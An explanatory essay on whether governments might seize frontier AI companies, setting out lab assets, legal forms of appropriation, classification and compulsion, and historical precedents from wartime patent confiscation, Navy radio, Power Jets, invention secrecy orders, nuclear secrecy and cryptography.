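# State seizure and the choice between concentrating and spreading frontier AI

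## What state seizure means and what a frontier AI company holds

State seizure happens when a government takes over private technology, bars its spread, or forces its holder to supply or change it, against the holder's will. If a government may one day do this to the most capable AI, is it safer for few organisations to hold that AI, or many? Seizure is easier when one company keeps the technology in a handful of buildings. But spreading the technology gives more people access who could misuse it, and a government that expects it to spread may seize it first. The three main responses are to publish the models, develop them in more companies and countries, or give the companies stronger legal protection.

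The question became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In June the government barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026).

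### The company's assets

A frontier AI company, or lab, is one of the few firms able to train the most capable general AI models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, counted three or four in early 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI. Their assets differ a great deal in how easy they are to take or to protect.

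| Asset | Copy | Move | Hide | Make it work by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) | Easily | Easily, over a network | Easily in storage, less so in use | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Computing hardware | No | Slowly and in plain view | No | Yes, with people to operate it |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but new data may stop coming |
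| Unpublished methods | The written part | The written part | Yes | Only with people who understand them |
| Staff | No | They can leave by themselves | A few people, not a whole company | Attendance perhaps, effort no |

Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the company's help. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared without a long training run, which limits how well the weights can be hidden. The model also might not do everything its new owner wants. In a fictional scenario by jhallard, a government obtains a model that refuses some military requests because training built the refusals into its weights. Removing the refusals requires more training, and people who know how to do it.

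Hardware is the easiest asset for a government to find. Chips sit in large data centres, and Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier company leaving the United States would need to move millions. Much of the hardware belongs to other companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres, so a government can cut off a lab by pressuring its cloud provider. jhallard estimates that a state could give existing capacity to another lab within weeks, if that lab can get it running. Redirecting new chip orders takes months or years.

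Data and written methods are files, so anyone who can copy weights can copy them too. But a lab also uses new data from its customers, whose feedback and unusual cases help train the next model. That supply stops if the customers leave after a seizure.

Unpublished methods include training routines, details of model design and evaluation tools. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of these algorithmic secrets separately from the protection of weights. The separation makes sense because weights give a thief or a state one model, while methods help to build the next. But as jhallard observes, a rival lab knows at once what to do with extra chips, while it may struggle to adopt an improvement that depends on another lab's design. Much of the most valuable know-how is also tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten skills that people and teams have and that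 do not pass to whoever takes the assets.

The company's remaining asset is its staff. A government can install new managers, but jhallard argues that it cannot make a researcher stay or try hard. The essay's best evidence is Meta, which hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and by early 2026 had still not caught up with the leading American labs. But Meta was using money to build a new team, so its failure is indirect evidence about whether a government could keep an existing team together by force. Governments do have some leverage over researchers, many of whom are on visas. Redwood Research also doubts that researchers who left could compete with the remaining labs using only the expertise in their heads.

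The staff's bargaining power may not last either. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard expects a lab that depends on 15 executives and largely automated research to be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers.

### Appropriation, classification and compulsion

Appropriation means that a government takes ownership or operating control of an asset, wholly or in part, with or without payment. It covers most of what lawyers call expropriation. *Expropriation: A Sequel* (2012), a report by the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, defines direct expropriation as a compulsory transfer of title or outright physical seizure, and uses "nationalization" mainly for takings across a whole industry or economy. The report also covers indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses all or nearly all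 of the investment. Indirect expropriation counts as appropriation here only if the state ends up in control of the asset.

Taking only part of a company still counts as seizure, as when a government orders the company to issue it shares. The proposed Public Wealth Fund that Tech Times describes, to which OpenAI would donate shares, would not be a seizure as long as OpenAI was free to refuse.

Classification leaves ownership in private hands but forbids disclosing or spreading the technology. It covers export bans and orders that stop a company from moving its chips and weights abroad, as well as secrecy rules. Redwood Research argues that a US president could block such a move under existing export-control and emergency-powers laws without asking Congress, while taking the company over would require Congress to agree. If so, classification is much easier to impose than appropriation.

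Compulsion also leaves ownership unchanged. The government orders the holder to supply, alter or prioritise a product, or punishes refusal. In the United States the main instrument is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry on national defence grounds. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, sorts the demands a government might make under it. The mildest and best established is a demand for priority in buying a product already on sale. The law is less clear on how far a government can force a company to accept a new contract, or to supply an existing model without the usual restrictions on its use. An order to retrain the model would go furthest, and Rozenshtein thinks it would look much more like a demand for a new product. A credible threat is often enough to make a company comply, in which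 case there may be no order for a court to examine.

A government can mix these forms, such as by ordering a company to supply a model to the army and forbidding it to sell the same model abroad. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that talk of nationalization can obscure the real issue of who keeps a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decisions. Formal seizure is the far end of a range of government control. Soft nationalization is a move toward that end, in which the government gains control through contracts, orders, rules and stakes without taking full ownership.

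### Where ordinary government stops

Regulation is hard to tell from seizure because a rule can cost an owner as much as a taking would. American law first distinguishes them by purpose. Justia's *When Property is Taken* explains that a government exercises eminent domain when it takes property because the public needs it, and its police power when it prevents a harmful use. The Supreme Court added in 1922 that regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", a standard that is open to dispute. UNCTAD's criteria are more specific. A measure is regulation if it genuinely pursues a legitimate public aim, such as health or safety, and is non-discriminatory, proportionate and respectful of due process.

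Lawyers use these tests largely to decide whether the state owes the owner money, not whether the state has acquired a powerful technology. A government that forces a company to sell at full market value has still seized it, even though the sale may be lawful. So it is also necessary to look at what the state gains. Ordinary regulation sets conditions that any company can try to meet, but it does not give the state the technology for its own use.

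Companies can accept regulation in this sense while objecting to particular orders. In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. It complained that the export order had neither. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its criteria are close to UNCTAD's.

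Taxation takes money under a general rule and leaves the technology with the company, although a tax aimed at one company until it gave in would amount to compulsion. In procurement the state is a customer, and a company that refuses loses only the sale. Theft differs from seizure because the thief claims no legal authority over the holder. Better computer security is the right defence against a foreign intelligence service that copies a lab's weights, but it is of little help against a government with a court order.

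Three invented cases put more pressure on these lines.

**A safety rule blocks a release.** Suppose a law requires every developer to show, before release, that its model will not help people make biological weapons, and one company's model fails. This is regulation, because the company keeps the model and can fix it and try again, and the state has gained no use of it. If the law instead permanently banned the release of all models above a certain capability while government agencies went on using them, that would be classification. Every company would still face the same rule, but the state would have something that it denies to everyone else.

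**An agency orders a company to hand over its weights.** It relies on the same safety law and says it wants to inspect them. If its staff test the model on the company's machines, this is still regulation. If they take a copy that the agency may run for its own purposes, it is appropriation, even though the company keeps its own copy and can go on trading. This goes beyond compulsion because the agency can then use the model without the company.

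A physical appropriation is still a taking when it arises from a regulation, according to a Supreme Court position cited in an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Constitutional protection also extends to intangible property, according to *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, a compilation by the Congressional Research Service, so weights are not excluded because they are only numbers. It is less clear whether copying a file counts as *physical* appropriation, because the owner can still use the file, whereas the owner of a field or a truck loses the use of it when the state takes it.

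If a company is free to refuse a ministry's contract, declines because it dislikes the terms, and the ministry buys from a competitor, that is procurement. If the ministry then forbids its other suppliers to deal with the company to make it reconsider, the ministry is penalizing the refusal, and that is compulsion. The same ban can instead be a precaution, since a ministry may have honest reasons to distrust a supplier. Huamani reports that courts ruling under different laws have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's label for Anthropic was a punishment or a precaution.

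### Few holders, many holders, or better-protected ones

Concentration means that one or very few organisations hold frontier capability, in few places. Diffusion means that many hold it, which can happen in two ways. Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify them. Distributed development means developing frontier models in several companies, countries or physically separate sites, without necessarily publishing their weights.

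Open release and distributed development can each exist without the other. A single company could train the best model in the world in one data centre and put the weights online. Ten companies in ten countries could each train a frontier model and publish none of them. Barnett and Scher contrast a US National Project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, with a "Light-Touch" path, on which private companies continue much as they do now. They expect the second path to lead to the open release of highly capable models, but this is a forecast about how companies will behave and doesn't follow from the definition of distributed development.

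Open release and distributed development also spread different assets. Open release spreads weights, and no government can be sure of recalling every copy, but it does not give anyone chips, a research team or the data for the next model. Distributed development spreads all of those, though a government can still seize whatever lies within its own borders. Several companies now compete at the frontier, but the American leaders answer to one government, and Redwood Research finds that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. A fifth American lab would make the industry less concentrated but would not put any of it beyond the US government's reach.

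Legal insulation is a different kind of response because it leaves concentration as it is. It uses laws, treaties, contracts and corporate structures to make seizing a company harder or more expensive. Investment treaties already do this. According to UNCTAD, nearly all bilateral ones contain an expropriation clause, which an investor from one country can use to claim compensation from the other country's government. Most of these treaties still allow expropriation under certain conditions, so they mainly require the government to pay for what it takes. How well they protect a company depends on whether a government under pressure follows the rules. jhallard assumes it will not, because it can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers when the stakes are high enough.

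## When governments take ownership of private technology

jhallard expects a government under pressure to rewrite the law to get hold of private technology, as the United States did during the First World War. Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents in 1917 and confiscated the patents in 1918. That year it also took less than four months to reverse the effect of a Supreme Court decision that threatened the Navy's supply of radios. These takings and Britain's 1944 purchase of a jet engine company differ mainly in what the government got, which ranged from documents alone to a whole company with its staff.

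### German chemical patents

German firms dominated organic chemistry in America before the First World War. They received 70 percent of US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012). The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. In March 1918 Congress gave the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy assets, the power to sell them, and a week before the Armistice it confiscated all enemy-owned patents.

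The Chemical Foundation then licensed the patents on the government's behalf. Any genuine American person or company could get a licence on equal terms by paying a royalty, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. The royalties were below market rates and brought the Foundation nearly $700,000.

Moser and Voena wanted to know whether access to these inventions made Americans invent more, or whether cheap foreign technology discouraged them. They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 in 19 classes of organic chemistry, which the patent office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. In 336 of the subclasses, American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent. The other subclasses served as the comparison group, since they had the same tariffs and the same improvements in scientific education but no licences. In simplified form, the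 equation is:

US inventors' patents = β × (licensed subclass, after 1918) + γ × foreign patents + subclass effect + year effect + error

The subclass effect removes permanent differences between kinds of chemicals, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them at once. β is then the number of extra patents per year in a licensed subclass. Moser and Voena estimate it at between 0.151 and 0.255, depending on the controls, which is a rise of 24 to 40 percent over the average of 0.619 patents per subclass per year. Their abstract gives a more conservative figure of 20 percent.

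Moser and Voena found that Americans had 0.087 more patents a year than other non-German inventors in the same subclasses. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no measurable rise. This suggests that the wartime disappearance of German competitors does not fully explain the American increase. Their absence would have helped Americans most in the fields Germans had dominated, but it would have helped other foreigners too. The Germans also came back quickly, with 353 US patents in 1930 against 259 in 1911.

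A second problem is that American firms chose which patents to license. They tended to choose fields where Americans were weak, which probably makes the estimate too low. When Moser and Voena instead counted all the confiscated patents available for licensing in each subclass, licensed or not, they still found about 9 percent more American patents for each one. But the study counts patents, which are only a rough measure of useful invention.

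The gains were also slow to arrive. Most licences date from 1919 to 1922, but the effect first became statistically significant in 1927 and reached full strength in 1931. One reason is that the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. When the German company BASF patented its process for making ammonia, it gave exact temperatures and pressures but left out details of the catalysts, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

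The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's patents and all of its production machinery, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was meant to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. This is some of the best historical evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. Firms also seem to have learned mainly by making the products themselves. For Du Pont, its own licences had roughly four times as much effect as those held by other firms.

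### The Navy and radio

A 1912 US law let the president, in wartime or public peril, close radio stations or put them under a government department, with just compensation for the owners. Under this law, the Navy took operational control of all stations on 7 April 1917, a day after the United States entered the First World War, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* by the retired naval captain Linwood Howeth (1963).

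Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to make the arrangement permanent and complained of interference between stations and poor discipline on the air. Officials also distrusted American Marconi, the only important American radio operator, because a British firm controlled it. A bill to push private companies out of ship-to-shore radio was still in committee when the war came, so Daniels used wartime money to buy stations instead. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, puts the price of the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents at $1.6 million. The Navy also bought American Marconi's coastal stations, and the New York Herald (1918) reported that the two purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111.

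After the war Daniels asked Congress to approve the monopoly. A congressman accused him of buying the stations without Congress's consent; a similar objection defeated President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses, and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. The Navy's emergency powers were temporary, and President Wilson set 1 March 1920 for returning stations to their owners, but the Navy kept the ones it had bought.

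The Navy had more success in keeping the British out. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful transmitter for transoceanic radio, and in 1919 British Marconi offered more than $3 million for 24 of them. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, talked General Electric's directors out of the sale. They appealed to the directors' patriotism, and Bullard told one director that the president took a personal interest.

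This left General Electric with no buyer for its expensive alternator. In October 1919 it founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to use the device, and RCA took over American Marconi's business. The British shareholders sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. RCA gained a virtual monopoly on American long-distance radio.

The government put no money into RCA and took no shares. But RCA's articles of incorporation limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock, required all directors and officers to be American citizens, and let the government take part in running the company if the directors agreed. Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative, and Bullard attended 29 of 32 board meetings. American Marconi's employees moved to RCA together, and the only difference for them, in a phrase Howeth quotes, "was a different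 company name on the pay check".

British Marconi gave up its American business without a formal order, because its owners thought a law might follow. This was close to soft nationalization, although General Electric benefited most.

### Using an invention first and paying later

The Navy could not lawfully build a good radio even when it controlled the stations, because several companies held patents on the necessary parts. After a court decision in 1916, neither Marconi nor its rival De Forest could make the three-element vacuum tube without the other's consent. The Navy had its suppliers use the inventions anyway. A 1910 act let patent owners sue the government for compensation, and lower courts thought this protected the suppliers too.

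In March 1918 the Supreme Court held the suppliers liable, and manufacturers threatened to stop production. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to De Forest accepting, on the government's behalf, some responsibility for patent claims. In July Congress gave the suppliers general protection.

The rule survives as 28 U.S.C. 1498. If the government or its contractor uses a patented invention without a licence, the owner can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" (govinfo, *Patent and copyright cases*). The owner has no claim against the contractor, because Congress meant to free contractors "entirely from liability of every kind", according to a Supreme Court passage in KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. The government can therefore start using an invention immediately and dispute the compensation later.

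The dispute over radio claims took years. Seven companies claimed a total of $14.86 million, and 17 others made claims without naming a figure. A government board studied 1,400 contracts and in 1921 recommended awards of about $2.87 million, or 7 percent of what the government had spent on the equipment. Marconi cut its list of infringed patents from 350 to four. Congress declined to pay the awards directly and left the claims to the courts, which according to Howeth eventually settled nearly all of them. Howeth praises the board's fairness, and although he was writing the Navy's history, the companies' willingness to drop so many claims gives this view some support.

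The right to payment was worth much less to Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood, two British civilians who invented a system for aiming battleship guns at distant moving targets. The system included the most advanced analog computer of its day, according to Rutgers' *How a Stolen Secret Transformed Warfare and Changed the Global Balance*. In *Analog Superpowers*, the historian Katherine Epstein (2025) argues that both the Royal Navy and the US Navy pirated the system. She also finds that the British Admiralty feared becoming dependent on one supplier.

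In Britain, Pollen and Isherwood received £30,000 in compensation in the 1920s as a result of a royal commission's findings. In the United States, they had to prove that the Navy's equipment used their invention, but the government would not let them see the equipment. A court accepted the government's claim of secrecy privilege in 1937. The inventors then sued the Navy's supplier, Ford Instrument, which Roosevelt had promised in April 1918 to indemnify. In *Pollen v. Ford Instrument Co* (E.D.N.Y. 1939), they asked for drawings of devices the company had sold to other customers. The US government also intervened in that case, and later courts cited the appeal ruling to support contractors' immunity.

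The dispute even hindered wartime cooperation. In 1940 the British scientist Sir Henry Tizard had trouble getting details of one of Ford's gun-aiming devices from the US Navy. According to Tizard's diary, which Epstein quotes, an American admiral explained that people might later suspect the British of passing the information to Pollen and Isherwood for their lawsuit.

Under American law, what happened was closer to appropriation than to theft, as Epstein calls it, because Congress had given the government a way to use patents and given their owners a claim for money. But an owner who cannot see the equipment has little chance of enforcing that claim. The rule would not help a government much with frontier AI either. It covers inventions described in patents, but labs keep their weights and best training methods unpublished, so a government that was free to use them would still have to obtain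 them.

### Power Jets

Britain took over a whole company, including its engineers. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had formed Power Jets with private investors in 1936 to develop the jet engine. One of its engines powered Britain's first jet flight in May 1941. By then the company depended heavily on the government. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle, official secrecy made it hard to raise private money. In 1940 the ministry gave production orders to other companies and decided to keep Power Jets for research.

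Whittle was the first to propose nationalization, in April 1943, but he wanted the government to take the whole gas turbine industry. He argued that the private shareholders of Power Jets were the only ones who had risked their money, while other firms had received the company's patents and know-how along with government contracts. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, decided to nationalize only Power Jets.

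The Treasury at first set a limit of £100,000. In January 1944 the ministry offered £135,000 and refused to go to arbitration, and the directors reluctantly accepted. Grace's Guide gives the final sum as £135,563 10s. Formally, the government bought the company, without a confiscation law like the one Congress had used against German owners. But the directors were hardly free to refuse, because they had little chance of raising money elsewhere and no independent valuation. Whittle, who had offered to surrender his shares, got none of the money, though he later received £100,000 in official awards.

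Cripps told Parliament in April that the purpose was to make Power Jets a centre for gas turbine research that would share its results with private companies (Hansard 1944). The engineers kept building and testing engines until the end of the war. Then the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment, confined it to research and development, and left manufacturing to industry.

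Whittle resigned in January 1946, and 16 of the company's specialist engineers left together. A member of Parliament claimed that they refused to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants" (Hansard, 1946). The minister regretted the departures but was confident that he could find other staff. According to the newspaper report *More Resignations*, another four engineers and four draftsmen left after officials announced that it was a good time to go for anyone who did not want to become a civil servant.

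Although the government lost much of Whittle's original team, it kept the jet engine industry, and the engine itself did well. Rolls-Royce had taken over a production contract and a factory for Whittle's engine in December 1942, and General Electric in America had received an engine in 1941. A 1946 newspaper article, *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, observes that many companies had added to the team's work by the end of the war. The University of Cambridge's *Frank Whittle* states that responsibility for developing the jet engine passed to Rolls-Royce, Armstrong Siddeley and American manufacturers.

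### Government stakes in companies

A government can also take a share of a company and leave the managers in place. In August 2025 the United States acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. President Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive earlier that month, so it is hard to say how freely Intel agreed. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

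China has gained more say with much smaller stakes. Under its system of special management shares, a state-backed investor buys around 1 percent of a technology company's operating subsidiary and receives special rights. In 2021 one such investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the three directors. The other two can outvote that director, but the government also licenses and censors the company's products, and its representative hears about decisions before the company makes them.

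The size of a stake is a poor measure of control. A minority shareholder can control a company if it appoints most of the directors, or if the other shareholders are too scattered to outvote it. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held only about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but had the right to appoint the whole board. A veto gives a narrower kind of control. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A government with the same right in an AI company could stop the company from moving its data centres or weights to another country, even if the government owned almost none of the stock.

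In June 2026, President Trump raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times. He argued that the public should share in the profits. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that Trump was still exploring the idea later that month. In early July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to go further.

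These were still proposals in early July. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not held talks about a government stake. It is unclear whether any of the companies had transferred shares by December.

A gift of 5 percent would not by itself give the government control of OpenAI, but it would make the government a part-owner of companies that it also regulates and buys from. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. The government might regulate companies it partly owned less strictly, or favour them over their competitors. It might also use its power as a regulator and customer to get more out of a small stake than the shares alone would allow. If every leading company were required to contribute shares, the government would be seizing them from any company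 that objected.

### Spreading the knowledge and keeping the team

Power Jets lost its team while its technology spread, so a seizure can have both effects at once. The two effects seem to have separate causes.

Knowledge spread when the government gave many firms access to it and those firms had people who could use it. The Chemical Foundation licensed German patents to 326 American firms, but few had the skills to use them at first, and learning took most of a decade. Jet technology spread faster because the British government had sent engines, drawings and contracts to other manufacturers years before it bought Power Jets. Those manufacturers already had experienced engineers and could still get help from Whittle's team. The 1944 purchase itself probably did little to spread the technology.

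Staff seem to have decided whether to stay based more on the work than on who owned the company. American Marconi's staff kept running the same radio service under a new owner in 1919. At Power Jets, the engineers worked under state ownership for well over a year before key staff began to leave in October 1945, and the 16 who resigned did so when the government was ending their chance to develop engines for production. The end of the war is another possible explanation, since they no longer had a patriotic reason to stay and could find other jobs. Still, if they had found state ownership alone intolerable, more of them would probably have left sooner.

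An AI company's researchers might react the same way. A minority stake that left their projects alone would give them little reason to leave, but an order to stop building new models and act as consultants to other labs would repeat what happened at Power Jets. If they left, the government's loss would depend on whether other labs could do their work. Britain could do without Whittle's engineers because Rolls-Royce could already build the engine. Winthrop had no experienced American manufacturer to turn to for Bayer's drugs. A government that seized a lab far ahead of its rivals could be in Winthrop's position if the staff left.

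## When governments classify private technology or bar its spread

A government that only bars a technology's holder from spreading it does not have to run anything, so it can avoid the loss of staff that Britain suffered at Power Jets. It must still control what other people learn, publish and work out for themselves. The United States has tried to do this with patent applications, nuclear weapons, lasers and cryptography, and in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's AI models.

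### How a secrecy order works

Inventors who want a patent must describe their invention to the patent office. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block further disclosure of that description.

The patent office first looks for applications whose disclosure might harm national security. It must show these to the Secretary of Defense, the nuclear authorities and other agencies, according to PolicyRisk's *§181 Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Withholding of Patent*. If the head of an interested agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The office may keep examining the application but will not publish it or grant a patent while the order lasts.

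USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a patent office notice, describes three types of order. The mildest controls exports but otherwise leaves the applicant fairly free to use the technical data. Another puts the data under the ordinary rules for classified material, and a general order covers everything else. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *§186 Penalty*.

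A secrecy order lasts one year, but an agency can renew it a year at a time for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. Applicants can petition to disclose the invention or to end the order. The USPTO forwards these petitions to the defence agency that wanted the secrecy, and that agency decides whether to relax it. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to end an order and 20 for disclosure or modification.

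Applicants can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. The right begins when the patent office tells them it would approve the application if there were no order, and ends six years after it grants a patent, according to PolicyRisk. An inventor may find it hard to prove damage, because the order prevented the sales that would have shown what the invention was worth.

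At the end of fiscal 2024 there were 6,471 secrecy orders in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office lifted 40 orders that year and imposed 356 new ones, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The most recent count, from the video *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543 in fiscal 2025.

Most of these orders cover work by government employees or contractors, who have less reason to object. According to the video, only 18 new orders in 2025 covered private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists considers such orders constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking, and it notes that the government has not released its criteria. The Act would cover little of a frontier lab's work anyway, because a lab can avoid patent office review by not applying for a patent.

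### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The government used an earlier version of this system far more widely during the Second World War. It issued about 11,200 orders, on inventions as varied as radar and synthetic materials (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). That was roughly one order for every 25 patents filed, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

Reviewers from four agencies judged the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted it. A contemporary observed a "natural tendency" to be cautious. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

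Because the secrecy orders ended suddenly, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross could therefore study the effects of secrecy by comparing long periods with short ones. He also compared firms that received orders at high rates with firms that received few, and looked at whether they changed the fields in which they patented. He identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government records and left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

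Firms with many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among firms outside the wartime research programme, probably because the government was not buying their inventions and the orders kept them from selling to anyone else. Large firms were less affected. At Du Pont, which Gross studied separately, secrecy seems to have delayed the sale of new products.

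Later inventors also built less on the secret work. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents from 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Gross attributes the gap to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since officials were still working out their review procedures in 1940 and may have chosen different kinds of inventions to keep secret. But the result fits the evidence from the confiscated German patents, where wider access led Americans to invent more.

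Secrecy did achieve its purpose. Gross searched other patents and the wider literature for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found that they seldom appeared before the end of the war. The government had intervened before publication, and most of the people who knew the secrets were Americans it could prosecute.

### Nuclear weapons and information "born secret"

Congress gave nuclear technology its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which combined classification with appropriation. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion). It also banned patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for producing fissile material, revoked existing patents of this kind, and promised their owners just compensation.

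The Act's secrecy rule was broader than a secrecy order. It covered all data on designing nuclear weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The rule applied even if no official had reviewed or stamped a document. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the usual reading, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government file.

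From 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors under licence, but it kept the secrecy rule and the ban on weapons patents. *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a page from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), still lists two sections of nuclear law alongside the invention secrecy statute.

The government tested the secrecy rule in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for six months, until a newspaper printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether a rule that makes privately developed ideas secret is constitutional.

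Publication ended the case against the magazine, but its readers still could not have built a bomb without fissile material, which takes enormous plants to produce and which the state controlled. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the American project, tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain, which the 1946 Act had cut off from American information, built its own by 1952. Control of the material kept bombs from private groups and poorer countries much more effectively than from determined rich states.

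### Gordon Gould's laser

Gordon Gould wrote down a design for a laser in November 1957, as a graduate student at Columbia University. He then joined a small company called TRG, which asked the Defense Department for money to build it. In 1959 the department gave TRG nearly $1 million, about three times what the company had requested, and classified the project. Gould could not get a security clearance because of his earlier involvement with communists, so he could not work on the project.

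TRG had asked for the contract and accepted its conditions, so from the company's side this was procurement, not seizure. For Gould it was closer to classification, because he had not agreed to give up the work. A company's consent does not settle whether the state has taken something from the people whose knowledge the company depends on.

Theodore Maiman built the first working laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in May 1960, outside TRG's secret project. TRG also had technical problems, so it might have lost the race even with Gould on the project. But the government had excluded the person who understood the idea best by requiring clearances, and it had no way to stop a competitor who had read the open literature.

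### Cryptography

Anyone with a computer and enough knowledge of mathematics can use a new encryption method, without rare materials such as plutonium. Cryptography is therefore the best test of whether secrecy can still be effective after a method is published.

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, as older systems required. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it, and *Scientific American* invited readers to write in for a copy of their paper. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, warned in a letter that publishing such work might violate arms export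 law. MIT held back the copies for a while, then sent them out.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the same methods between 1970 and 1974, and Britain kept them secret until 1997. Nobody leaked the work, but the secrecy was of little use once the Americans had reinvented it.

In April 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions at the NSA's request. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order in June. It withdrew Nicolai's in October. These cases show that public criticism can defeat a secrecy order, but they don't show that publishing an invention can, because the government gave in before either invention was widely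 known. It might have held out in a less embarrassing case.

The government could also control encryption through export rules, which treated strong encryption as a munition that needed a licence to leave the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict in the same way as a disk. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version and rebuilt the program.

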